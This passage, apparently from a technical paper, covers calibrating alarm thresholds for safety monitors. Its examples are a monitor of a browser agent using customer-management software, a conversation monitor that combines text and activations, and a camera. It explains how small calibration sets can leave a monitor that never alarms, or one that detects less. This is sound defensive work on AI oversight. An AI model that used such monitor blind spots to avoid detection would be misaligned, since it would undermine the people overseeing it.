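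In a second test, the method had too little data to set a usable threshold. The monitor, which had an AUROC of 0.87, watched an agent operating customer-management software in a browser. Only 23 independent normal cases were available for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed to limit the false alarm rate to even 10 percent. The method therefore set the threshold to infinity, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Its false alarm rate of zero would look perfect in a summary table, but the monitor would give an operator no protection, so software should report it as missing.

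Small calibration sets can reduce detection even when the method finds a threshold. On the high-stakes conversations collected by McKenzie and colleagues, a monitor that combined text and activations reached an AUROC of 0.957. With a false alarm budget of 5 percent, it detected 64 percent of high-stakes cases, and its actual false alarm rate was 0.7 percent. The rate was probably this far below the budget in part because the calibration set had only 69 normal cases, which forced the method to choose the most cautious threshold available. More calibration data might therefore improve detection without adding delay.

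For a camera, the amount of data required depends on what counts as a case. Suppose the goal is at most one false alarm in ten hours, or 360,000 frames. If each frame is a case, the engineer needs about 1.08 million normal frames, or 30 hours of recording, and the guarantee would still be invalid because neighbouring frames are not independent. If each case is an hour of driving, the engineer needs 29 separate hours to show that no more than 10 percent of hours contain a false alarm. This takes about as much recording, but only the hours need to be independent of one another. They should come from different days, roads and weather, in roughly the mix the car will encounter in use.
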